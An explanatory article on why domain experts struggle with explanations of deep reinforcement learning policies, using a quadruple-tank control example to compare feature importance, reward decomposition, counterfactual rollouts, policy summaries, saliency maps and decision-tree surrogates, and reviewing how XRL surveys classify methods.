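# Why domain experts struggle to use explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies

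## Learned policies, their users and the claimed gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent learns using a neural network. Researchers have applied the method to chemical processes, energy systems and robots, and some have proposed using it to advise doctors on treatment. A trained network outputs actions without reasons, which the field of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to supply. Much of this work is meant for experts in fields such as engineering and medicine who do not know machine learning, but whether it helps them is disputed.

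### Four water tanks

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. *Teaching Multivariable Control Using the Quadruple-Tank Process* (Johansson, Horch and colleagues, 1999) describes a laboratory rig from Lund, Sweden, that makes all of these concrete. Two pumps feed four tanks. Pump 1 sends part of its water into Tank 1, a lower tank, and the rest up to Tank 4, which drains into Tank 2, the other lower tank. Pump 2 sends part of its water into Tank 2 and the rest up to Tank 3, which drains into Tank 1. The task is to hold the two lower tanks at target levels, or setpoints. Each pump changes the level in both, at different speeds.

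In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a simulation of the rig, using the *PC-Gym* software (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024). The state, which is the information the agent has at a given moment, consists of six numbers: the four water levels and the gap between each of the two lower levels and its setpoint. Every 20 seconds the agent picks an action, which is a pair of pump voltages, each between 0.1 and 10. During training the setpoints jumped every 40 steps so that the agent would learn to follow any target.

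The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\left[100(\hat h_{1,t}-\hat s_{1,t})^2 + 100(\hat h_{2,t}-\hat s_{2,t})^2 + \|\hat v_t-\hat v_{t-1}\|^2\right]$$

where $\hat h_1$ and $\hat h_2$ are the two lower levels, $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$ their setpoints and $\hat v$ the pair of voltages, all on normalised scales. Every term is a penalty, so the best possible score is zero. The first two terms punish squared level errors. The last punishes abrupt pump changes, far more lightly: a level error of 0.1 costs one point, and it takes a jump of 1.0 in a pump's normalised voltage to cost as much.

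A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less the later rewards count. Kim and colleagues used 0.9. A reward ten steps away, 200 seconds, then carries about 35% of its face value, and one 40 steps away about 1.5%. The Q-value is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

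$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

Q-values let an agent accept a loss now for a larger gain later. But they are a poor way to inform an operator, because two situations that an operator would treat very differently can have the same Q-value. For example, ignoring pump changes, a permanent error of 0.1 in one tank gives a Q-value of −10, and so does a single step with an error of about 0.32 followed by perfect tracking.

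With only a few states, a table could hold a Q-value for every state and action, and a learning algorithm could correct the entries one by one. But a table for states described by six continuous numbers would need a trillion rows if each number were divided into a hundred levels. A neural network replaces the table with a formula containing many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) alongside others that estimate their value (the critics). Training ran for a million steps, or about 230 days of simulated plant time. Anyone can print the resulting weights, but nobody can point to the one that stands for "Tank 2 is about to overfill, so ease off pump 1".

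### A right move that looks wrong

In the settings that Bloor and colleagues publish for the simulator, each valve sends 20% of its pump's water directly into the lower tank and 80% to the upper tank on the far side. Pump 1 therefore mostly serves Tank 2, with a delay, and pump 2 mostly serves Tank 1. To raise Tank 1 and lower Tank 2, the operator needs to speed up pump 2 and slow down pump 1. Slowing pump 1 immediately reduces the direct flow into Tank 1, but the extra water from pump 2 still has to fill Tank 3 and drain down. So both levels first move in the wrong direction, with Tank 1 falling and Tank 2 rising, before they reverse.

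Control engineers call this an inverse response. Kim and colleagues saw it when they ran their trained agent, at around 4,000 seconds in Tank 1 and around 5,000 seconds in Tank 2. They attributed it to the coupling between pumps and levels. When they simulated the opposite pump action for 200 seconds, the dip in Tank 1 shrank, but the inverse response in Tank 2 grew and overall control got worse.

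The valve settings determine whether the problem exists. Johansson and colleagues show that the process has the underlying property, called "nonminimum phase", whenever the two direct fractions add up to less than one. Here each fraction is 20%, so they add up to 0.4. The researchers also use the fractions to derive an index of which pump should control which tank. For these settings the index is about −0.07, and a negative value means that the obvious pairing, pump 1 for Tank 1, is wrong.

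Boilers behave the same way. Control Engineering's *Inverse response is deceptive* describes a drum of boiling water whose level drops when cold water flows in, because the cold water cools the drum's contents. A simple feedback controller responds to the drop by reversing its own correct action, and the water level and the controller's output then oscillate.

People make this kind of mistake too. Some students who used the rig in Stockholm, all of whom had taken a basic control course, mistook a slow response for a faulty design and stopped the experiment to look for the fault. There was no fault, because the controlled tanks respond almost ten times more slowly when the valves are in the difficult setting. Johansson and colleagues report this as a teaching anecdote, without saying how many students were involved, and it concerns slowness more than wrong-way moves. Still, the students were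 doubting controllers they had designed themselves. Rusli, Ang and Braatz, who taught with a four-tank rig in Illinois, write that chemical engineering students find the property behind inverse responses subtler than other concepts.

An operator watching a learned policy also worries that the policy may be bad. Bloor and colleagues trained three algorithms on the tanks for 50,000 steps each, and all three fell well short of a controller with perfect knowledge of the process. Soft Actor-Critic came closest, but its normalised shortfall was 0.58, compared with 0.014 on a stirred reactor, and it held Tank 1 noticeably off target. A necessary dip and one caused by a badly trained network look alike from the control room. Helping the operator tell them apart is probably the most useful thing an explanation could do here.

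### Who is asking

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list the need to explain policies to operators among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. They argue that the people who own and run real systems need reassurance about a controller's goals and insight into its failures, especially when the policy has found an unexpected way to do the job. They built tests for the other eight obstacles but not for this one, saying that evaluating explainability objectively "is not trivial".

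Part of the difficulty is that different people want different things from an explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, distinguishes developers, who want to debug and improve a model, from decision-makers, who want to make informed decisions with appropriate trust, and from people affected by those decisions, who may want to contest them. A developer of the tank controller might ask why the level in Tank 3 has so little effect on the network's output. A process engineer, a domain expert who is skilled in the task but need not know machine learning, would ask why pump 1 is slowing down and when Tank 1 will recover. A lay user would ask even simpler questions, such as "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?", which *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes from IEEE P7001, a transparency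 standard.

Different users also need explanations in different vocabularies. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of medicine, where doctors would want an explanation in the concepts of their specialty and patients would want one in everyday words. But people don't always keep to one role's viewpoint. In an interview study cited in the *Scoresheet* paper, participants took the viewpoints of several roles at different times, including roles that were not their own.

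The word "expert" is ambiguous in this literature. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) suggests that an expert inspecting an agent offline could understand an explanation listing the relevant inputs, while users who know nothing of the underlying model might find it unsuitable. "Expert" here means someone who knows the model, so a process engineer with thirty years at the plant would count as one of the uninformed users. Kim and colleagues use the word inconsistently, writing "domain experts" in their abstract and "non-experts" in their introduction for what seem to be the same people.

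### One action or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, such as pump 1 slowing down at 4,000 seconds. A policy summary describes the agent's overall behaviour, often through a selection of important moments. Neither replaces the other. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues observe that curated demonstrations show local behaviour but give little insight into an agent's global strategy, so users have to guess its intent from what they see. A summary may leave out the moment that alarmed the operator. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) adds a third target between these two, a particular sequence of interactions. A sequence seems the natural thing to explain for an inverse response, because the dip only makes sense together with the recovery.

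Methods also differ in when they make a policy readable. Some produce a policy that people can read by design, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Bloor and colleagues cite an example from process control, where Lawrence and colleagues gave the policy the form of a PID controller, a standard industrial device that computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Other methods keep the network and explain it afterwards ("post hoc"), for instance by training a surrogate policy, a simpler model that imitates the original. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods at the time mimicked and simplified a complex model, and that few researchers built a simple one from the start.

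A surrogate that imitates a policy may not be fully faithful to it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the policy and environment it describes. A surrogate can be easy to read but wrong about the network exactly where the network behaves oddly. A policy that is readable by design avoids this problem, but does not guarantee that users will understand it. An operator could know every setting of a PID controller and still be surprised by the dip in Tank 1, because the plumbing causes it.

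### The claim and the evidence it would need

In September 2025 Kim and colleagues put the complaint about all this in a compact form. They see a gap between complex policies and domain experts, and blame the "limited comprehensibility" of XRL results and the "isolated coverage" of current approaches, which leaves users unsure what to use. That makes three assertions:

1. The output is hard to comprehend. Even with the relevant plot in front of them, people have trouble drawing a meaning from it.
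2. Each method covers only one aspect of the agent's behaviour, such as which inputs mattered or what rewards lie ahead.
3. Users do not know which method answers their question.

Kim and colleagues cite no user study for any of the three, and some of their wording is cautious (users "may struggle" to identify the right method). They work in chemical engineering departments, at Seoul National University and Purdue, so they are close to the experts in question and their complaint carries some weight as testimony. They also use it to argue for their own system, in which language models choose the method and put its output into words.

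The claim about comprehension needs an experiment more than the others do. Domain experts would have to see an explanation and then do tasks with right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, while a comparison group did the same tasks without the explanation. Asking people to rate explanations can't replace such a test. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to work out an agent's goal from explanations, and their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy. Most of their ratings of the explanations did not correlate with accuracy at all. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) argue on principle, in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, that people's belief that an explanation is useful does not establish that it is. Lay participants are cheaper to recruit than engineers, but their results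 may not apply to engineers. An engineer who knows the hydraulics might learn more from the same plot, or might mistakenly see in it what a sensible human operator would have been doing.

Anyone can assess coverage without study participants, at least at first, by checking what a method computes. Kim and colleagues' comparison with three earlier systems already qualifies their claim. One of the three, by Towers and colleagues, handles input importance, expected outcomes and alternative actions together, so the isolation is a matter of degree. But determining whether a missing aspect matters requires a record of what domain experts ask.

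To test the third assertion, researchers would have to give people a question and several methods, record which method they pick, and check whether it could have answered the question. Kim and colleagues tested whether software can make that choice, which doesn't show how badly people make it. The assertion is still plausible, because Saulières reports that XRL researchers have not agreed on how to classify their own methods, and a plant operator is unlikely to find the methods easier to tell apart.

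People also make the separate claim that the tools go unused. Kim and colleagues come close to it when they write that the shortcomings hinder adoption in industry. Supporting it would require counts of how many sites run a learned policy, how many of those offer explanations, and how often staff open them. Even a low count would not show that people avoid the tools because they can't understand them. A plant without a learned policy has nothing to explain, and the other eight obstacles listed by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, including scarce data, delays and safety limits, may be enough to stop it from adopting one. The claim is false as a blanket statement, because *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) draws on interviews with ten practitioners who frequently use XRL methods, in areas that include recommender systems, autonomous driving and wind farm control. But the interviewers spoke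 only to reinforcement learning practitioners who were frequent users, so the interviews provide little evidence about operators and doctors.

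## What each type of explanation shows and leaves out

At 4,020 seconds into a simulated run of the four-tank process, Tank 2 was far from its setpoint. Judging by Kim and colleagues' published results, their agent turned pump 1 up and pump 2 down. An operator could ask which readings drove that decision, what the action was expected to achieve, what a different setting would have done, or whether the agent always behaves this way. Researchers have a separate family of methods for each question.

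### Which readings drove the pumps

Feature importance scores each input by how much it influenced the action. Kim and colleagues used scores based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the rule with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do it alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The value for player $i$ is

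$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big)$$

where $F$ is the set of all players, $C$ is a group that does not yet include $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that group earns. In words, let the players join in every possible order, note how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins, and average the changes.

For a pump, the players are the six inputs and the payoff is the voltage. An analyst treats some inputs as unknown, calculates the average voltage the network would then choose, adds one input back and records the difference. Covering every combination of the six inputs means evaluating 64 subsets. The six inputs' scores add up exactly to the difference between the voltage the agent chose and its average choice with every input unknown. Kim and colleagues used DeepSHAP, a shortcut for neural networks that calculates how strongly each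 simple block of the network responds when its inputs differ from their averages, then chains those responses together through the layers.

At 4,020 seconds, the largest score for pump 1's setting was +5.8, from the error in Tank 2, and the largest for pump 2's was −1.35, from the error in Tank 1. An engineer who knows the valve settings would find this reassuring, because pump 1 mostly feeds Tank 2 and the network has evidently learned the crossed pairing. Someone who doesn't know them might suspect that the labels are swapped. Both readers also need to know that the scores are measured from an average action, not from zero, and which sign the error takes when a tank is too full.

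There are two ways to treat inputs as unknown. One is to fill them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Beechey and colleagues point out that an input the network never uses can then receive credit because it is correlated with one the network does use. Tank 3's level could score highly for this reason. The other is to draw the missing values without regard to the known ones, which produces impossible states. If Tank 1's level is 0.1 and the error drawn for it is 0.3 above the setpoint, the setpoint would have to be below the bottom of the tank. Such a state never occurred in training, so the network's output there may be meaningless.

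Neither option shows the operator whether the action was good. Beechey and colleagues separate three things an explanation can be about: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (what follows from it) and predictions (what someone estimates will follow). Their example is a car that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign contributes to the behaviour. But the left turn leads to the destination by a route of equal length, so the sign contributes nothing to the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip, so the sign contributes to both. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes.

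They propose hiding an input only in the state being explained, letting the agent act on the remaining inputs there and follow its normal policy everywhere else, and measuring how much return it loses. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), by the same three researchers, had proposed a version for performance. For the tanks, the method would show how much worse control gets if the agent can't see Tank 2's error at 4,020 seconds, which is closer to what an operator wants to know. But the 2025 paper gives only the theory for continuous actions such as voltages. A worked example would have required estimating how often the agent visits each of infinitely many states.

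When the input is an image, researchers draw the scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes several ways to make one. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of solid colour across the image and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls at each position. Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle instead and adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. SARFA measures changes specific to the chosen action. The tank controller reads six numbers, so a bar chart can show their scores. If its input came from a camera, it would need a saliency map, and the operator would have to decide what the highlighted pixels depict.

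### What the agent stands to gain

Reward decomposition opens up the Q-value. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, object that a single number hides both when an agent expects rewards and which rewards they are. Kim and colleagues split it both ways at once:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_{t,k}\mid s,a\right]$$

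The index $t$ counts steps into the future and $k$ counts objectives. The three objectives for the tanks are Tank 1's error, Tank 2's error and pump movement. The pieces add up to the ordinary Q-value.

There are several ways to obtain the pieces. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes an agent that learns a separate Q-function for each objective, with the networks sharing their lower layers. The agent still maximises the total. It must receive the rewards separately during training, so someone must first sort them into types that people understand, such as "enemy damage" and "ally damage" in the strategy games that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses as an example. Towers and colleagues instead modify the estimator to predict each of the next $N$ rewards. Kim and colleagues did not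 change their agent. They had a language model rewrite the reward function to return its three terms separately, then ran the simulator forward from the chosen state and recorded the resulting values. This avoids retraining but requires a simulator, which many plants don't have.

For the state at 4,000 seconds, the chart shows a penalty for Tank 2 that is large right after the action and then shrinks quickly. Tank 1's penalty also falls, and the penalty for moving the pumps fades as the voltages settle.

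This example uses invented numbers to show what the split adds. Suppose the agent's action leads to one series of rewards and the operator's preferred alternative leads to another. The discount factor is 0.9, and the two series are the same after three steps.

| Step | Weight | Agent's reward | Discounted | Alternative's reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.400 | −0.25 | −0.250 |
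| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.090 | −0.30 | −0.270 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −0.016 | −0.30 | −0.243 |
| Total | | | −0.506 | | −0.763 |

The agent's choice looks worse for the first 20 seconds but is better overall. It loses 0.15 at the start and gains about 0.41 over the next two steps. An operator who saw only the two totals would know that the agent preferred its own action, but not that it expected a bad first reading.

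The same totals can also be split by objective. Suppose the agent's −0.506 consists of −0.312 for Tank 1, −0.135 for Tank 2 and −0.059 for pump movement, while the alternative's −0.763 consists of −0.305 for Tank 1, −0.458 for Tank 2 and 0 for pump movement. The agent does slightly worse than the alternative on Tank 1 and pump wear, but much better on Tank 2. This split shows the trade-off between the tanks, but not that the loss comes first. The operator needs both splits to learn that Tank 1 will look bad briefly so that Tank 2 can do better.

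Feature importance for the action could not have revealed any of this. If the two reward series in the table were swapped while the network, the state and the reference data stayed fixed, the agent's choice would become a mistake. Every Shapley score for the voltage would stay the same, because the calculation uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

Reward decomposition doesn't show which readings led to the action. It covers only what the designers put into the reward, so no bar in the chart would show an upper tank coming close to overflowing. Readers also need to understand that all the bars are penalties, that later penalties count for less, and that the agent stays in control throughout. In the invented example, a discount below about 0.46 would make the alternative come out ahead, even though the water would behave exactly as before.

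### What another setting would have done

Operators often have a specific alternative action in mind. A counterfactual rollout tests it by starting the simulator from the same state, replacing the agent's action, and plotting the result next to the original. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières instead uses "counterfactual" to mean the change to the input that would have changed the agent's choice, such as how much closer Tank 2 would need to be to its setpoint for the agent to leave pump 1 unchanged. A user who asks for "the counterfactual" could therefore get either kind of explanation.

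Kim and colleagues let users replace the action in three ways. The user can name the voltages. With pump 1 at 2.5 and pump 2 at 7.5 from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, Tank 1 overshot, Tank 2 fell short and the reward dropped well below the agent's. The user can also ask for a style of control, such as "conservative", which the software turns into a smoothing factor $\alpha$:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1})$$

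If the agent raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts and held it there (invented numbers again), a factor of 0.3 would give 4.6 volts, then 5.0, then 5.3. A factor above 1 exaggerates the agent's moves. For "opposite" behaviour, a second formula reflects those moves about the starting value, so the pump would drop to 2 volts.

Finally, the user can substitute a different controller. Kim and colleagues tried one that switched each pump between 8 volts and 1 volt depending on the error in a tank. It did worse than the agent, and the level in Tank 1 dropped sharply below its setpoint. But the rule paired pump 1 with Tank 1 and pump 2 with Tank 2, which is the wrong pairing at these valve settings, so the result is little evidence of how the agent compares with a competent controller. An engineer would notice this, but a less experienced user might trust the agent more than the comparison justifies.

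The length of the change also matters. Two hundred seconds is ten decisions, so these rollouts compare ten altered actions with ten original ones. They don't isolate the action at 4,000 seconds, which might have been wrong even though the sequence was right. Replacing only that action and then letting the policy resume would isolate it, and the discounted return would estimate the alternative's Q-value. But the effect of a single 20-second change might be too small to see on a plot, which is presumably why people ask about longer ones.

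A rollout shows that one alternative turned out worse than the agent's choice in a simulator. It doesn't give the reason for that choice, and it leaves out the alternatives nobody thought to try. If a valve is partly blocked in the real plant but not in the simulator, the simulated curves for both the choice and the alternative are wrong.

### Why an action is harder to explain than a label

Several of these methods come from work on classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. The label a classifier gives one photograph has no effect on the next, so an explanation only has to connect a single input to its output. There is also usually a correct label to compare with. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider reinforcement learning different enough that categories built for explaining classifiers don't suit it.

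Part of the reason for an action in a sequence is what happens later. Huber and colleagues note that a delayed reward may influence a decision without being discernible in the current state. At 4,020 seconds, none of the six readings shows that the tank levels will later recover. The recovery depends on the physics of the plant and on what the agent does next, and an action that is sensible if the agent eases off the pump two steps later could be a blunder if it doesn't. Nobody can list all the continuations either, because even with just ten settings per pump there would be 100 possible actions per step and $10^{20}$ sequences of ten steps.

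Explanations can also differ in what they explain. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three targets in reinforcement learning (behaviour, outcome and prediction), whereas supervised learning has only single predictions to explain. Even a single output can mix two meanings, since a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. When every action in a bad state has a low Q-value, most of that value comes from the state rather than the choice of action. A map of what influences the Q-value may therefore highlight things that make the situation good or bad but don't favour one action over another.

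### A few moments to stand for the whole policy

A policy summary is meant to show the operator whether the agent always handles a setpoint change this way, which none of the methods so far would do. It replays selected moments from a long run. The well-known HIGHLIGHTS algorithm ranks states by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, so it picks moments when the choice of action matters most. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also requires the chosen states to differ from one another. For the tanks, such a summary would probably show setpoint jumps, including the one around 4,000 seconds, with a few seconds of pump and level traces for each.

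A summary made of selected clips would omit the long quiet stretches, and any slow drift or needless adjustments to the pumps during them. It also wouldn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Viewers need to know that an algorithm chose the clips for their high stakes, or they may think the agent spends its whole day in difficulty.

Huber and colleagues indirectly tested how representative such a selection is. They needed ten states to represent 1,000 states of Pac-Man play when comparing 28 settings of a saliency method, so they checked whether each small set ranked the settings in the same order as the full 1,000. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selections did well only when the required difference between states was very high, and they did worse than randomly picked states when it was low. The test was about tuning software, and people may need different things from a summary. But it does show that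 ten important states can represent a policy poorly if they are too similar.

### Testing the stories that people draw from saliency maps

A readable explanation may still misrepresent the policy. Kim and colleagues corrected errors in their SHAP code partway through their study, which changed the scores slightly but not the conclusions. The original chart had looked reasonable, and no operator could have told from it that the code was faulty.

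In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had interpreted saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three. Some claims could not have been tested even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

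Atrey and colleagues turned each story into a prediction, then changed the game to test it. If the agent has learned the concept in the story, the bright regions should follow that concept when it moves. They altered the state of the game, using a version of the Atari games that allows this, so the game rendered the new image. A saliency method instead alters pixels, for instance by blurring them, which can produce images that the game would never show and on which the network's output may not mean much. They tested three stories on agents for two games, using three types of saliency map.

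The best-known example comes from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Because the tunnel lights up on saliency maps, people concluded that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks, tunnel included. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the saliency pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so "aims at tunnels" was too general a description of what the network had learned.

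The second story was about Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might use the score as a guide to where it was in the game. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and ran each version 50 times. The agent earned less reward in every version, by different amounts, mostly because it died early. The score's brightness on the maps hardly changed, so an observer with only the maps could not have told that the agent was doing worse. Correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

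The last story was that the agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, enemies did not consistently get brighter as they came closer. Atrey and colleagues write that there was no correlation, which is a little too strong because two of the five enemies showed a weak but statistically detectable correlation, in opposite directions. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, this had almost no effect on the brightness of any of the five.

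These experiments count against the stories more than against the maps. The Breakout map may have accurately shown a network that treats tunnels on the left and right differently, and the human reader supplied the general concept. The evidence is also limited to two games and one training method, and the researchers chose stories they found popular, unusual or interesting. Their conclusion that saliency maps should be used for exploration rather than explanation seems right to me, because a map can suggest a hypothesis that somebody then has to test.

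Huber and colleagues tested the maps without relying on people's interpretations of them. They used five methods to make maps for agents playing four Atari games. In one check, they scrambled the network's learned weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change. Most did, but the Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when they scrambled the output layer, which affects the decision most directly. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes across all actions, and the problem largely disappeared when they measured only the chosen action.

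In a second check, the researchers covered the whole image and uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest on the map. If the map is right, the agent's original choice should quickly regain its advantage over the other actions. On Pac-Man, with black as the cover, SARFA scored 1.70 on this measure and a random map scored 0.06. With random noise as the cover, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. Changing SARFA's settings to suit the noise reversed that result, but its score with the black cover then fell to about the level of a random map. No method did well on every version of the test, even though the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings. They attribute this partly to flaws in the methods and partly to the fragility of the tests.

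*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make saliency maps for a single agent in a few states and interpret them by eye. It reports only two known earlier studies that analysed such maps quantitatively and systematically to learn about agents' attention.

### A tree small enough to read

A surrogate policy can also be unfaithful to the agent, but its faithfulness is easier to measure. To build one for the tanks, an engineer runs the trained agent, records thousands of states with the voltages it chose, and fits a decision tree to the data. The fitting software finds the yes-or-no question that best separates high voltages from low ones, such as whether Tank 2 is more than 0.05 below its setpoint, then does the same within each resulting group. Each path ends in a leaf with one pair of voltages. To explain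 the decision at 4,020 seconds, the operator follows the answers down to a leaf.

A decision tree gives the operator a rule, covers the whole policy and requires little more than the ability to read a flow chart. It doesn't show the rule's purpose or what will happen to the water. The rule describes the tree's decisions, so it explains the network only where the two agree.

A tree that matches the policy more closely has to be larger. Suppose pump 1's voltage rose smoothly from 0.1 to 10 as a single input changed. A tree with three levels of questions has eight leaves, so it can produce only eight voltages and would be off by up to 0.6 volts. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves and an error below 0.005 volts. But the agent has six inputs, and dividing each into eight bands takes 262,144 leaves, with 18 questions on the way to each. A fitted tree would need fewer, because it can use large leaves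 where the policy barely changes. Still, an operator can take in eight rules at a glance but won't read thousands.

An average accuracy figure can make a small tree look better than it is. In a run of 400 steps, the setpoints might jump every 40 steps, with the agent manoeuvring for four steps after each jump and otherwise holding the pumps almost steady. A tree that got every steady step right and every manoeuvre wrong would match the agent 90% of the time, but it would be wrong about the manoeuvre at 4,020 seconds, which the operator wanted explained. The engineer can give the manoeuvres more weight when fitting the tree, but a tree of the same size then has fewer leaves for everything else.

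One way around the trade-off is to explain only one state at a time. LIME, one of the five methods that Huber and colleagues tested, fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered versions of a single state. The model can be small because it only has to be accurate near that state, but it can't explain how the policy will respond to the next setpoint change. Another way is to have the tree control the pumps in place of the network. The tree then describes the controller exactly, but the tanks may track their setpoints less closely. Beechey and colleagues describe simpler agent models as trading expressivity for transparency, and the loss in tracking could be considerable on a process with an inverse response.

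If the network keeps setting the voltages, the engineer can at least display the tree's voltages next to the network's. The operator would then know not to rely on the tree's rule for a decision where the two differ widely.

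## Literature reviews on the number of methods and how few are tested on people

Kim and colleagues' third assertion is that users do not know which method answers their question. Users have many methods to choose from. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which Saulières published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, reviews more than 250 papers.

Saulières started with 12 earlier surveys, collected the papers they discuss, followed those papers' references, and searched Google Scholar for words such as "interpretable" and "transparent". A paper qualified if it proposed or used a way to explain an agent or make it transparent, regardless of how often it had been cited. The cutoff year was 2024. The collection is broad but incomplete. The 12 surveys do not include Bekkemoen's *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (2023), which reviewed 189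 studies. The collection also includes about 30 works whose main aim was not explanation, such as agents that split a task into subtasks to perform better. Saulières lists them because their structure is readable.

Saulières sorts the papers by what the method explains and how it does so. Of the works reviewed, 176 explain a whole policy, 90 a single action and 13 a sequence of interactions, with some works counted more than once. Half of the works on whole policies (88) put the policy into a readable form such as a tree, a set of rules, an equation or a short program. In 54 of these, the agent learns in that form from the start, and in the other 34, a surrogate model imitates the agent's policy. The largest group of works on single actions (54) uses feature importance. Of those, 32 use saliency maps, which only suit agents that take images as input.

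The tank operator's problem is a sequence, a dip followed by a recovery, so it falls into the smallest group. Saulières suspects that sequences get little attention because researchers are influenced by work on classifiers, which explains either one decision or the whole model.

### The same method under different headings

An engineer who wants to ask the controller "when do you slow down pump 1?" could use a method that Hayes and Shah published in 2017. It matches the question to a template, finds the states in which the agent takes that action, and describes them in a sentence. But the engineer would have trouble finding the method because reviews classify it differently. Saulières lists it among methods that make the agent's environment readable by grouping similar states. Bekkemoen discusses it with methods that communicate an agent's intended actions. Wells and Bednarz (2021) count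 it as policy summarisation, and Milani and colleagues put it under directly generated explanations, together with several saliency methods.

Reviews also group the same methods differently. Verma and colleagues' 2018 method produces a short program that imitates a trained network. Wells and Bednarz group it with Hayes and Shah's method and with HIGHLIGHTS-style replays of important moments. Saulières classifies the program as a surrogate policy and the replays as a policy summary, and places Hayes and Shah's method in neither category.

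Reviewers sometimes disagree on points that matter to operators. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna and colleagues sort methods by how many time steps bear on a decision. According to Bekkemoen, they place reward decomposition among the methods that deal with immediate consequences, yet Bekkemoen recommends it to people who want to know about later ones. Either view is defensible, depending on whether the method splits the Q-value by objective or by time, but neither classification separates these two kinds of decomposition.

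Researchers are aware of the problem, and they tend to respond with a new classification scheme in each survey. Puiutta and Veith borrowed their categories from explainable AI in general, sorting methods by whether they explain one decision or the whole policy, and whether the policy is readable by design or explained afterwards. Milani and colleagues replaced these categories with feature importance, the learning process and environment, and policy-level behaviour. Qing and colleagues object that those groups overlap, because a policy written as a program fits under both feature importance and policy-level behaviour. They instead group methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

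These disagreements are about which heading a method belongs under. Everyone involved may agree on what Hayes and Shah's method computes. But searching by heading only works well for someone who already knows roughly what the method is called. Saulières hopes that the new taxonomy will lead readers quickly to work that answers their question. Its first step might help a process engineer, who can tell whether they want to understand one pump movement, one episode or the controller's general behavior. The second step sorts methods by how they explain, so using it requires knowing what a surrogate or a saliency map is.

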